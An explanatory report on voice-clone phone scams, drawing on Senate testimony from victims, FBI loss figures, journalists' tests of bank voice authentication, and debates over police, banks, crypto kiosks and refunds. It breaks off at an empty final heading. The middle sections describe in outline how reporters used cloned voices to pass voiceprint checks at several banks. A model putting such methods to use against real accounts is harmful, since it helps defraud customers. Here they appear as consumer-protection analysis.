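# Voice-clone scams before Congress: what victims, banks and security experts have said, and the case for duties on voice-cloning companies

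## What have victims of voice-clone scams told Congress, and how much of it is established?

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. Since 2023 several Americans have told the US Senate about telephone frauds in which they heard what seemed to be a relative's voice. They describe two kinds of fraud, both older than cheap voice cloning. In a family-emergency scam, or grandparent scam, a supposed relative in trouble calls and asks for money at once, often with an accomplice who plays a lawyer or a court clerk. In a fake kidnapping call, or virtual kidnapping, the caller demands a ransom for someone who is safe and knows nothing about it. In both, the criminal needs to get the money before the family reaches the real person.

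The victims' accounts are recorded in written statements, which witnesses submit to the committee, and in hearing records, which the government prints afterwards and which include the spoken testimony and the senators' questions. Committees use testimony to learn about a problem, and they do not test it as a court would, with opposing counsel and forensic experts. Testimony is therefore good evidence of what someone heard and did, but weaker evidence of how the criminals carried out the scam.

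### Jennifer DeStefano, June 2023

DeStefano, a mother of four from Scottsdale, Arizona, testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law on 13 June 2023. Her written statement, *Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the fullest version of her story.

On a Friday afternoon that January, DeStefano's 15-year-old daughter, Brie, was in northern Arizona with her father, training for ski races. DeStefano was getting out of her car at her younger daughter's rehearsal when she got a call from an unknown number. She nearly ignored it but answered in case it was a hospital. She heard Brie's voice, sobbing that she had "messed up". A man ordered the girl to lie down and put her head back, and the girl cried out that bad men had her. Then the man took over the call. He said that if DeStefano told anyone, he would drug and assault Brie and leave her in Mexico.

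DeStefano muted him and ran inside screaming for help. One mother at the studio went out to call 911 while another helped the younger daughter, Aubrey, call the family. The man wanted $1 million. When DeStefano said that was impossible, he lowered the demand to $50,000 in cash. She asked for bank details, but he refused because a transfer would be traceable. He told her instead to get into a white van with a bag over her head and the money with her.

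While DeStefano stalled, the mother who had called 911 came back and told her that the emergency service knew of a scam in which AI copies a relative's voice. DeStefano did not believe it, because she thought nobody could fake her daughter's sobs. Then the other mother reached DeStefano's husband, who found Brie resting in bed. Even then, DeStefano needed to hear from Brie herself, and asked her again and again whether it was really her.

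When she called the police afterwards, they treated the scam call as a common type of prank. They offered to have an officer phone her, which would have meant another call from an unknown number. They said there was no crime because nobody had been kidnapped and no money had been transferred, but lawyers at a later hearing disputed this.

Friends and neighbours then told DeStefano their own stories. One mother had taken a call from someone posing as her son, who used the boy's unusual nickname, while he was safe in class. DeStefano's own mother had heard what sounded like DeStefano's brother asking for money to pay a hospital bill, but realised it was not him because of the wording.

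### Gary Schildhorn and the families in the video, November 2023

Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer with more than 40 years in practice, testified to the Senate Special Committee on Aging on 16 November 2023. His written statement (Schildhorn 2023, in *Modern Scams*) differs only in small details from his spoken account in the hearing record (Senate Special Committee on Aging, *Modern Scams*, 2024).

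In February 2020, Schildhorn was driving to work when his phone rang and he heard what sounded like his son Brett, crying. The caller said he had hit a car driven by a pregnant woman, had perhaps broken his nose, and was under arrest, and that a public defender named Barry Goldstein would help. Schildhorn promised to call right back, but the caller told him he couldn't because the police had taken the phone.

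"Goldstein" called before Schildhorn could look him up. He said Brett had failed a breathalyser test. When Schildhorn objected that his son would never drink and drive, Goldstein replied that an energy drink that morning might have caused the result. He gave Schildhorn a case number and a telephone number for the court. The person who answered that number claimed to be at the Montgomery County courthouse, confirmed that Brett was in custody and said bail was $90,000, of which Schildhorn had to pay 10 percent. The person also said the county's bondsman was away, so the lawyer on the case would have to post the bond. Goldstein agreed to post it for $9,000, payable through certain kiosks, and said he was leaving for the airport in two hours. Schildhorn later learned that the kiosks converted cash to bitcoin.

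Brett's father was on his way to the bank when he called his daughter-in-law so that she could warn Brett's office. The office connected her to Brett. Minutes later, Brett video-called his father and pointed to his nose to show that it wasn't injured.

Schildhorn kept Goldstein talking in the hope that the authorities would step in, and saw how well prepared he was. When Schildhorn said he could not find him in Martindale-Hubbell, a directory of lawyers, Goldstein promptly sent a forged entry. Goldstein broke off contact only when Schildhorn asked for his Social Security number. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the story, and Schildhorn told the senators that 20 to 25 people from around the country had since phoned him, all of whom had heard from Barry Goldstein and lost money. In his written statement he put the number at "dozens".

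The committee also played a video featuring DeStefano, Amy Conley of New York, Janis Creason of Dauphin County, Pennsylvania, and Terry and Elva Holtzapple of Potter County, Pennsylvania, with their neighbour Jake Rothermel. Most of them describe the car-accident story that Schildhorn heard: a daughter in tears, then someone claiming to be from "the court system", a probation agency or a public defender's office. In two of the clips, the scammers wanted $15,000 to keep her out of jail. One woman was about to drive to the bank for cash to give a courier when she realised it was a scam. Rothermel made the enquiries that saved the Holtzapples. Everyone in the clips seems to have found out in time, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told the hearing about a New York case in which scammers demanded $50,000 and the scam worked.

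### Deborah Del Mastro, July 2026

Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, did pay. She testified to the same committee on 29 July 2026 about a call she received that May. In her written statement, *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), she recalls a man who said he had her daughter and asked whether she suffered from panic attacks. He then put a crying, panicking voice on the line that apologized to Del Mastro. The man said that the daughter had witnessed a drug deal and that his boss in a Mexican cartel wanted $20,000.

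The caller kept Del Mastro on the line for five and a half hours, listening for any sound that she was getting help. She sent $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart. He claimed that the transfer had gone wrong and told her to send it again, but she could not afford to, so he had her send another $500 from a Walgreens. By then she had locked her keys in her car and had to call her husband, Paul. The man turned to Paul's bank accounts, and Paul sent $1,700. About four hours into the call, the daughter's voice came back and said very sadly that she was sorry and loved her mother. A second, harsher man then asked for $2,000 more and settled for $1,200, which brought the total to $5,400. The caller said he had released the daughter at the entrance of another Walmart. When Del Mastro did not find her there, she called her daughter, who answered from work.

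### Was it a cloned voice?

Officials and reporters have mostly assumed that the voices were cloned. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) described DeStefano as the victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam". Courthouse News reported that an AI had generated the voice. Senator Marsha Blackburn also stated this as fact in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a speech on the Senate floor the day after the hearing. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's page *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) listed Del Mastro as "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam", although she did not mention AI in her statement and wrote, in capitals, that it was her daughter's voice.

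In 2023 Faith Karimi reported for CNN, in *'Mom, these bad men have me'*, that law enforcement had not verified any use of AI in DeStefano's case. Schildhorn explained that he had inferred the use of AI in his own case, because he recognised Brett's exact cadence and AI was the only explanation he could come up with for how the criminals had got it.

A recording of the call would help most to settle such a case, because an analyst could look for traces of synthesis and compare the voice with the real person's. A voice-cloning company's records of which sample a customer uploaded and what text they entered would also help, as would the contents of a suspect's computer. None of the three witnesses reported having any of this evidence, and none reported an arrest. Scottsdale police gave CNN audio of the 911 call, but in Karimi's extracts the other mother talks to a dispatcher while DeStefano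 shouts in the background, and the supposed daughter is not heard. The dispatcher recognised "a very popular scam" and asked about gift cards. DeStefano remembers hearing second-hand that the dispatcher also brought up AI, but that is not in the extracts.

The crying, above all, persuaded DeStefano that the voice was Brie's. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Karimi that a decent clone could be made from under a minute of audio for as little as $5 a month, and that scammers were already using the tools. But as far as he knew, the software of early 2023 could not produce a wide range of emotion, such as the voice of a terrified child, though he would not rule it out. Brie had a public Instagram account with videos from her ski races, so the criminals could have found a sample of her speech, but it is much less obvious where they would have found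 one of her sobbing.

These frauds also worked before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. Steve Weisman, who teaches white-collar crime at Bentley University, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging in 2023 that the family-emergency scam was about 14 years old. Karimi wrote that fake kidnappers have played generic recordings of people screaming. Frightened parents can also help the deception by supplying the child's name. In the 2023 video, Terry Holtzapple recalls that the caller said only "mom, mom, mom", and that his wife answered with their daughter's name. Schildhorn addressed the caller as Brett, and by his spoken account the fake courthouse asked for his son's name. A supposed broken nose explains an odd-sounding voice, and a question about panic attacks prepares a mother for one. These are recollections of chaotic minutes, and a caller may have used a name that nobody remembered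 to mention, but the accounts fit a scam without voice cloning at least as well as one with it.

Some of the related stories fit a human actor better than a voice clone. DeStefano's neighbours told her of calls in the voices of young children who had no phones and appeared nowhere on social media, so it is hard to see what anyone could have cloned. "Barry Goldstein" was evidently working through a long list of families. Cloning a voice for each call in 2020 would have required a recording of each relative, whereas one good actor who could sound tearful could have played all the sons.

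But Schildhorn heard several connected sentences, which give a father far more to judge a voice by than screams do. The technology also existed. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told the same hearing that the often-quoted figure of three seconds of audio to clone a voice dates from 2020. Del Mastro's case is the strongest of the three on technical grounds. Farid's doubt concerned the software of early 2023, and he expected that it might soon be out of date. Del Mastro also heard the voice twice, hours apart, and took it for her daughter's both times. Cloning is plausible in all three calls and most likely in hers, but nobody has shown it in any of them.

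Crime statistics can't settle the matter either. Siobhan Johnson, an FBI spokesperson, told Karimi in 2023 that the bureau had seen no rise in virtual kidnappings since the new AI tools arrived. But there were no data on how many people received such calls each year, so the statement is not good evidence against cloning as a driver of the crime.

### How much money is involved

The totals senators cited in 2023 cover fraud of every kind. Senator Bob Casey, who chaired the Aging Committee, said Americans lost $9 billion to frauds and scams in 2022, 30 per cent more than the year before. Older adults reported losing over $1.6 billion of it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, estimated that older people's true losses could be as high as $48 billion, because many victims never come forward. Grandparent and person-in-need scams ranked tenth on the committee's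 list of that year's top ten scams. No agency figure for AI scams was available, and Casey said he and other members would write to ask the FTC to track them.

The FBI has since begun to do so. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from the public, and its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints for that year, with losses of nearly $21 billion. People over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion, up 37 per cent on 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Politicians and campaigners often quote that sum when discussing AI, but it covers every kind of reported internet crime.

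In its report for 2025, the FBI counted $893 million in losses from 22,364 complaints "referencing AI", a label it had not applied in earlier editions, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Older adults lost $352 million of that total, according to AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans.

The FBI gives no separate total for losses to voice cloning. Its ten largest crime types by loss, led by investment fraud at $8.6 billion, do not include it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* breaks down AI-related losses by type of scam. Investment scams account for $632 million. Fraud against businesses accounts for more than $30 million, but the FBI counts fake emails and cloned voices together in that figure. Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a family member, account for just over $5 million, less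 than 1 per cent of all AI-related losses.

That $5 million could be too low or too high. The FBI warns that its AI totals may be too low because victims often cannot tell that AI was used. iTnews infers the same from AI's small share of investment losses, but that share would also be small if most investment fraud still did not use AI. The figure could be too high because a complaint that mentions AI records what the victim believes, and someone in DeStefano's position would report a cloned voice in good faith even if there had not been one.

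Actual losses are higher than the reported totals because some cases go unreported. In *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026), Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, who testified alongside Del Mastro, put the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported sum. Even at 25 times the reported sum, losses to distress scams would be about $125 million, far below what Americans report losing to investment fraud. Money is also a poor measure of these calls, because people who paid nothing, such as DeStefano and Schildhorn, add nothing to the total.

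## Can a cloned voice get past a bank's voice check?

A criminal who can copy a person's voice might also use the copy to call that person's bank. Many banks, and some government agencies, let callers prove who they are by speaking a set phrase, a method called voice authentication. Nobody has shown that cloning was used in the calls to DeStefano, Schildhorn or Del Mastro, but it is easier to find out whether a clone can pass a bank's check. Anyone with an account can test this on their own account, and several journalists have done so since 2023.

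### How voice authentication works

The customer first has to enrol. According to the British bank Lloyds' *Voice ID* web page, the customer phones, proves their identity in the usual way, agrees to a recording, and repeats "My voice is my password" until the bank has at least three strong samples. Software turns these into a voiceprint, which the Australian Government Architecture, an official technology guide, describes as a mathematical model of the features that set one voice apart from others. Lloyds counts more than 100 such features, and the Australian Taxation Office counts up to 120, including pitch and tone.

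On later calls the customer says the phrase again, and the software scores how closely it matches the voiceprint. No two recordings match exactly, because lines are noisy and people catch colds, so the bank sets a threshold and accepts any score above it. Raising the threshold admits fewer impostors (false matches) but turns away more genuine customers (false non-matches). *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says most designers favour a high threshold because a rejected customer can try again or use another method. For biometric checks in general, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5 per cent.

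The 1 in 10,000 figure is the chance of a match for an impostor who makes no effort to imitate the customer. Cloning software is designed to reproduce the customer's voice, so a clone may pass a threshold that keeps out nearly every stranger. Raising the threshold can block more clones, but it also locks out customers whose real voices score no better than the clone. For this reason, NIST does not accept a low false match rate as sufficient proof of identity. It also notes that biometric traits are not secret, because other people can often obtain them online. Some systems therefore run a separate test for signs of a fake, called presentation attack detection.

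Banks had good reasons to adopt voice checks. The checks are quick, and as the Californian broadcaster KQED explained, the personal details banks used to ask for are no longer very private.

### The journalists' tests

Vice reporter Joseph Cox ran the best-known test in February 2023 and described it in *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023). He recorded about five minutes of his own speech and cloned it with a free service from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. (Because the voice was his own, a rule requiring the speaker's consent would not have stopped him.) He then called Lloyds Bank's automated line, typed in his date of birth and played the clone saying the passphrase. The system rejected the clone several times before it let him in. He could then see his balances and recent transactions and transfers. He did not report trying to move any money.

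Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional, gave better security than questions about personal details, and was backed by other layers of protection. The bank said it knew about synthetic voices and was taking countermeasures, but had not seen a criminal use one to defraud its customers. It also credited Voice ID with a significant fall in telephone-banking fraud. Cox partly agreed. He thought most customers were probably better off with Voice ID as long as such attacks were rare, though that might not hold for public figures with plenty of clear speech online.

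Two months later, Joanna Stern tested a clone of her voice on the credit card line of Chase, a US bank, for her *Wall Street Journal* column *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family* (2023). The clone, made from about 90 minutes of old videos, gave her name and address. The system accepted the voice and put her straight through to a representative, though this did not give her access to her money. When Stern had an intern call and imitate her, the system asked him for further proof. This was only one comparison, but it suggests that the software was telling voices apart and that the clone was close enough to pass. Chase replied that it used voice alongside other tools and that customers had to give more information before they could complete a transaction.

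In March 2023 a Guardian journalist in Australia used a cloned voice and a customer reference number to get into their own account at Centrelink, which handles government benefits. They needed nothing else, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. Cyber Daily reported that four minutes of audio and a free online tool were enough to clone the voice. By then 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million customers of the Australian Taxation Office had used voiceprints.

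In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the BBC's Shari Vahl also used a clone of her voice to get past the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. The clone came from a radio interview, so a stranger could have made it. But she called from her registered phone, which a thief would also have had to steal and keep unlocked. Halifax belongs to the same group as Lloyds, and its answer was almost word for word the one Lloyds had given Cox. Santander said it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID.

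### Have thieves done the same?

These tests show that a voice alone is weak proof of identity, but they are too few to show how often a clone succeeds. Each journalist made only a few calls, and one whose clone never got through would have had less reason to publish. The journalists also had an advantage over a thief because they knew their own reference numbers and held their own phones, though a thief could easily find a date of birth.

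None of them took money, but the information they reached would still be useful to a criminal. Cox used his cloned voice to reach a list of his transactions, and Vahl's programme had heard from a woman who trusted a caller posing as her bank because he knew about her transactions.

Lloyds and Santander said they had not seen this kind of fraud. A bank could mistake a good clone for the customer and miss the intrusion, especially if the caller only looks at the account. Emptied accounts are harder to miss because customers complain.

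ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and that roughly one banking call in 750 raised a fraud flag. The figures don't show how many callers got into accounts or what they stole. The magazine's example of a large theft involved deceiving an employee rather than a voiceprint system. A finance worker transferred $25 million after a call in the cloned voice of the company's chief financial officer.

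American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports on a March and April 2025 poll of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment firms. A third had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes as a result, while a fifth had no formal plan. Some of those deepfakes may have been video calls or forged selfies, so the poll doesn't show how often cloned voices were used on banks' phone lines.

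### The warning reaches Washington

On 4 May 2023 Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, cited Cox's article in a letter asking TD Bank how it used voice authentication (Senate Banking Committee, 2023). According to Vice, he also wrote to JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab.

In July, Brown and three other Democrats, Bob Menendez, Jack Reed and Tina Smith, wrote to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Their letter, which appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*, compared the replies and concluded that financial institutions had no "uniform and robust approach" to detecting and preventing AI-driven threats. It quoted none of the replies, so outsiders cannot judge whether that was fair. The senators asked the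 bureau to review the risks of voice cloning and act under its existing powers, but did not call for an end to voice authentication. The bureau had already told Cox that it would hold companies accountable for "shoddy practices", whatever technology they used. Biometric Update reported that at least two makers of identity software defended their products as safe and efficient.

At a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing in November 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had opened an earlier hearing by playing a clone of his own voice, asked Tom Romanoff how multifactor authentication could help. Multifactor authentication requires two or more different kinds of proof, so a copied voice is not enough. Romanoff answered that voice biometrics no longer suffice to identify a customer, and mentioned a reporter who had broken into their own account. He said banks were moving away from voice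 checks, though he named none. He added that banks might hesitate to require extra steps, because each one makes a service less convenient and some customers will not bother with it. When Blumenthal asked what could protect someone at home who hears a child's voice asking for money, Romanoff could not name a product that would authenticate the voice, and suggested a family password.

Altman gave his warning on 22 July 2025 at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks, not in testimony. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was interviewing him. *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive 'fraud crisis'* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that he said it terrified him that some institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. He called that "crazy" and said AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. *AI's voice mimicking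 software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gives a longer version of the remark, in which he was talking about using a voiceprint "to move a lot of money or do something else". Bowman made no commitment for the Fed, replying that this might be something they could think about partnering on.

Altman named no bank and offered no test results. "Fully defeated" also goes further than the journalists' evidence, since Lloyds's system rejected Cox's clone several times and none of the journalists moved money with a clone. But most of those tests date from 2023, and Altman, as the head of an AI company, is well placed to know what newer systems can do. He told the audience that OpenAI was not releasing such technology, but that some bad actor would. He also has a stake in what replaces voiceprints. Abdullahi (2025) noted in *Altman Warns of AI-Powered Fraud Crisis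 in Banking, Urges Stronger Security Measures* that Altman supports the Orb, a Tools for Humanity device meant to prove that a user is a real person.

Bankers and analysts responded in American Banker the following week. Jim Mortensen of the research firm Datos Insights said the industry had long known that fraudsters could fool voice checks. He and Adam Gill of Stearns Bank argued for keeping biometrics but combining them with other checks, such as a PIN, and with software that looks for fakes and for changes in how a customer types or swipes. Nuance, which sells voice authentication, had made a similar case in November 2023, according to Biometric Update. It argued that its system tested the voice against several other signals and that continuous upgrades would keep it secure.

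These replies don't rebut Altman's main point, because nobody who replied defended a voiceprint as the only check on a large transfer. The banks may also be right that voice checks are safer than security questions, whose answers leak in data breaches, but that advantage shrinks as cloning gets cheaper. Adding a second check helps only if a thief can't easily pass both, and in Cox's test the other check was a date of birth. Lisa O'Connor, who leads cybersecurity research at the consultancy Accenture, said in IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* that voice could serve as one factor among several, but that companies should phase it out.

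### What regulators advise and what banks do

In October 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, told firms to consider avoiding voice, video and text messages as factors in multifactor authentication, according to *Managing Cybersecurity Risks Arising from AI* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise. The department prefers digital certificates and physical security keys, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird (2024). It suggests that firms using biometrics choose technology that checks for a live person. Banks don't have to follow this advice.

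NIST's July 2025 guidelines are stricter. They allow some biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints, if the user also has a physical device that proves their identity, but they prohibit voice comparison. But NIST wrote them for people using government systems, so they do not bind a bank dealing with its customers.

Speaking for the American Bankers Association, Paul Benda told the Aging Committee that hearing a person no longer proves who they are (*Testimony of Paul Benda*, 2026). He was describing scams against customers, but the same reasoning applies to a bank's phone line, though he did not discuss banks' own voiceprints. He recommended layered defences and asked policymakers to support phishing-resistant login methods and digital driver's licences.

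Several institutions have kept voice checks. In August 2026, the Irish bank AIB was still promoting its check as a replacement for security questions in *What is Voice ID?* Its rival Bank of Ireland decided to add the technology in 2024, after the journalists' tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. In Australia, the tax office's January 2026 privacy notice covers callers who enrol a voiceprint (Australian Taxation Office, 2026). Centrelink callers could still enrol in March 2026 by saying "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*.

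One large supplier, Amazon, set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, the voice-check feature in its call-centre service, Amazon Connect. But it recommended that customers move to Pindrop, another voice-security company, and the consultant Simon Marchand told Biometric Update that Amazon had lacked expertise and invested too little. Amazon's withdrawal therefore looks more like a business failure than evidence that voiceprints are insecure.

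Steve Weisman, who testified alongside Romanoff in 2023, wrote in Scamicide's *Banks Are Wrong* (2026) that banks are wrong to call voice verification safe. Lloyds Bank tells customers on its Voice ID page that nobody else can use their voice to access their account information, but Cox's test of the same service casts doubt on that claim. Customers can opt out at any time, but some will then have to answer security questions, which Lloyds considers less secure.

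## What did witnesses ask of police, banks and payment firms?

A better voice check protects a bank's phone line but doesn't help a parent who is about to hand over cash. Much of the testimony about such parents concerned police, banks, shops and phone companies rather than the businesses that sell voice cloning, and it began with a complaint about the police.

### Is a failed scam a crime?

Schildhorn kept "Barry Goldstein" talking while he looked for help. He told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that the Philadelphia police turned him away because he had lost no money. The local FBI office turned him away too, saying it knew about the scam but that the callers used burner phones and agents could not recover cryptocurrency sent abroad. Scottsdale police had told DeStefano that there was no crime.

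Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, DeStefano's home state, called this a "huge blind spot in the law". A grandparent he knew well had received almost the same call. He asked the two lawyers on the panel, Schildhorn and Weisman, whether Congress should make unsuccessful attempts a crime.

Many states let people sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Schildhorn suggested strengthening those laws so that a victim who had paid nothing could still recover money for pain and suffering. Weisman replied that attempted extortion is already a crime, though he was open to a federal law aimed at this version of it. In his written statement, however, Weisman (2023) said that existing criminal laws are sufficient and that the focus should be on prevention.

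Weisman is right about the law. The federal wire fraud statute covers a scheme to get money by deception over interstate or international phone lines, whether or not the scheme works. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court confirmed that prosecutors don't have to prove the victim suffered a loss. Another federal statute makes it a crime to threaten, across state or national borders, to injure a person in order to extort money, which fits the call to DeStefano. Schildhorn's caller threatened nobody, so attempted fraud describes his case better than extortion. States also have laws against attempted theft.

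A new offence would therefore have changed little for either family, because police would still have had to find the caller. Weisman pointed out that scammers may be abroad and can make any number appear on caller ID. Cryptocurrency can leave a trail, and he mentioned that the government had recovered money after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company. But criminals can hide the trail with mixers, services that pool many people's coins, and police are unlikely to put that much work into an attempted theft of $9,000. Suing for damages would face the same problem, as Schildhorn acknowledged when he told Kelly that "you can't find anyone to sue". He also asked for legislation to help identify the callers or trace the money, which would address that problem more directly, though he didn't say how it would work.

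Turning these victims away also wastes evidence. Schildhorn had a scammer still on the line and phone numbers that worked.

### Stopping the payment

Even if police can't find the caller, a bank may still be able to keep the victim from losing money. Schildhorn told Senator Gillibrand that the bank counter is the one point in the scam where the victim deals with someone outside the scammer's control. (The printed record attributes this answer to Weisman, but the speaker refers to "my son Brett".) A customer can't withdraw $9,000 from a cash machine and has to ask a teller, so Schildhorn suggested requiring banks to train tellers to ask questions about unusual cash withdrawals.

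The teller, unlike the victim, isn't frightened and has time to think. The withdrawal is also close to the last chance to help, since a courier can disappear with cash and nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. A warning from bank staff has worked in at least one case. In a May 2023 letter, members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging described an older couple who nearly lost $9,400 to a caller posing as their grandson, until a bank official warned them.

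Scammers have adapted to such questions. Benda, speaking for the American Bankers Association, told the committee in 2026 that scammers coach customers to lie about what a payment is for and to distrust the employee trying to help. Tellers also don't see payments made outside the bank, such as the smaller sums Del Mastro sent from a Walmart and a Walgreens.

Weisman wanted shops to step in as well. A cashier who sells someone a large gift card can ask who it is for, and may recognise the scam before the customer does. He praised the Stop Senior Scams Act, which Senator Casey championed, for its measures on gift cards and wire transfers. The 2022 law set up a federal advisory group to improve staff training at shops, banks and money-transfer companies, but it does not require cashiers to refuse a sale.

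The senators spent more time on cryptocurrency. Elizabeth Warren asked Weisman why scammers like it, and the two cited its anonymity and speed. Weisman said some of his clients had stopped fraudulent credit card payments with a phone call, which isn't possible with cryptocurrency. Warren was promoting her Digital Asset Anti-Money Laundering Act, which she said would make it easier for regulators to track suspicious transactions. Weisman supported it and compared it to the rule that banks must know who their customers are.

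Gillibrand raised cryptocurrency kiosks like the one Schildhorn used. Scammers had been sending older people to them to fix invented problems with their bank accounts. Weisman called the kiosks an "easy access road" to the scammers and said they were unregulated (the record misattributes his answer to Schildhorn). He exaggerated, because operators already had to register with the US Treasury as money-services businesses. But few rules limited how much a customer could pay in. California had just passed one, a cap of $1,000 per customer per day from January 2024. Under a similar cap, Schildhorn would have needed nine days to send $9,000 through one operator's machines, and his son would have phoned long before then.

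Tahir Ekin, who studies fraud detection at Texas State University, told the 2023 hearing that banks and others could use AI to flag sudden, unusual transactions and alert the customer, much as credit card companies do. He warned that such systems also raise false alarms.

Witnesses also wanted families to prepare. Weisman and Benda both recommended a secret word that a relative can give in a real emergency, and Weisman thought education was the best form of prevention. Schildhorn suggested asking a question only the real child could answer, such as a brother's middle name, but he doubted that people would think of it. He said it was "a lot to ask" of a parent who believes their child is hurt and in jail. DeStefano's experience supports his doubt, since she heard about voice cloning during the call and still believed she was listening to her daughter. Ekin said losses and victim numbers had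 surged despite better awareness campaigns. They might have risen faster without the campaigns, but a password is a weak substitute for a teller who asks questions, because it depends on a terrified person remembering it.

### What the banks want

Benda accepted part of this role in his testimony. He said banks train front-line staff to notice customers who are in a great hurry, insist on secrecy or seem to be taking instructions over the phone. Banks also use software to look for new payees and unusual behaviour, and the association was working on faster ways for one bank to ask another to hold or return stolen money.

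But Benda argued that banks come in too late to solve the problem alone, because a scammer may talk to the victim for days or months before the bank sees a payment. House Republicans had made the same point a week earlier, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House Republicans propose whole-of-ecosystem approach to combat fraud, scams* (2026). Benda cited a survey of 14 large banks in which scams impersonating the banks rose 150 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The survey was run by a banking trade group and concerns a different scam from the calls to parents, but it supports his claim that much of the deception happens on other companies' networks.

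Most of his detailed requests concern phone companies. He wanted providers that file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a federal register, to post a bond of up to $100,000 unless the Federal Communications Commission exempted them. That way, a firm set up to carry illegal calls couldn't simply disappear when regulators fined it. Providers would also have to verify that a caller has the right to use a number before vouching for it on caller ID, and check the identity and business of companies that want to make calls. He said one provider went from no calls to more than 136 million a month within two months of opening, and most of them appeared to be illegal. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Joint Economic Committee had already asked AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile in May 2026 how they monitor for scams, according to PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms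 to do more*.

Benda backed the SCAM Act, a bill that would make online platforms verify advertisers and investigate reports of fraudulent advertisements within 72 hours. He also wanted the government to provide a national anti-fraud office in the White House, grants for state financial-crime centres, and legal protection for companies that share warnings or delay a suspicious payment in good faith. The legal protection would help Schildhorn's teller, since a bank that holds up a genuine customer's money risks a lawsuit.

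Some of these measures would do little about the calls that parents described to the Senate. Advertising rules don't affect phone calls, and verifying the displayed number wouldn't have helped DeStefano, who answered a call from a number she didn't know. Stricter checks on who can use a phone network look more promising, because they could give police a name to start with. None of Benda's eight sets of recommendations would place a duty on voice-cloning companies, although he told the senators how cheaply criminals can now make a convincing voice.

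### Who should bear the loss?

Benda took no position on whether banks should repay customers who fall for a scam. US law mostly leaves the loss with the customer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits people's losses when someone else takes money from their account electronically without permission, including when a thief tricks them into revealing a password and then makes the payment himself. But if the customer makes the payment, even because of a lie, the law generally treats it as authorised and the bank owes nothing. The outcome is usually the same for bank wires, which come under state commercial law. People who send money abroad can cancel within 30 minutes if nobody has collected it, but Del Mastro's caller kept her on the phone for five and a half hours.

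Consumer advocates want the law to treat these payments more like stolen ones. A 2024 bill from Blumenthal, Warren and Representative Maxine Waters would have made the sending and receiving banks share the loss. Advocates argue that the sending bank can compare a payment with years of the customer's habits and the receiving bank gave the scammer an account, while the victim knows only what the caller says. Banks that had to bear the loss would also have more reason to stop the payment. Credit cards offer some support for this. Ekin and Senator Mike Braun both praised card companies for catching fraud quickly, and those companies have long had their own money at stake because federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. In his 2026 testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, Winters of the Consumer Federation of America described the problem as "way beyond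 personal responsibility".

Opponents reply that refunds would invite false claims and lead banks to block more legitimate payments, while the scammer would still keep the money. In *House Financial Services Committee “Fights Back” Against Consumer Scams* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred sanctions on scammers to shifting costs onto banks after a scam.

ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) notes that the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore, unlike the United States, can hold companies liable for failing to protect consumers from scams. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers who make a domestic bank transfer because of a scam.

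The case for making banks share these losses is good, but a rule like Britain's would miss most of the payments in the Senate testimony. DeStefano's caller wanted cash, Schildhorn's wanted cash deposited in a kiosk, and Del Mastro sent money to Mexico. The law would also have to cover money-transfer companies and kiosk operators to reach those payments.

### What Washington did next

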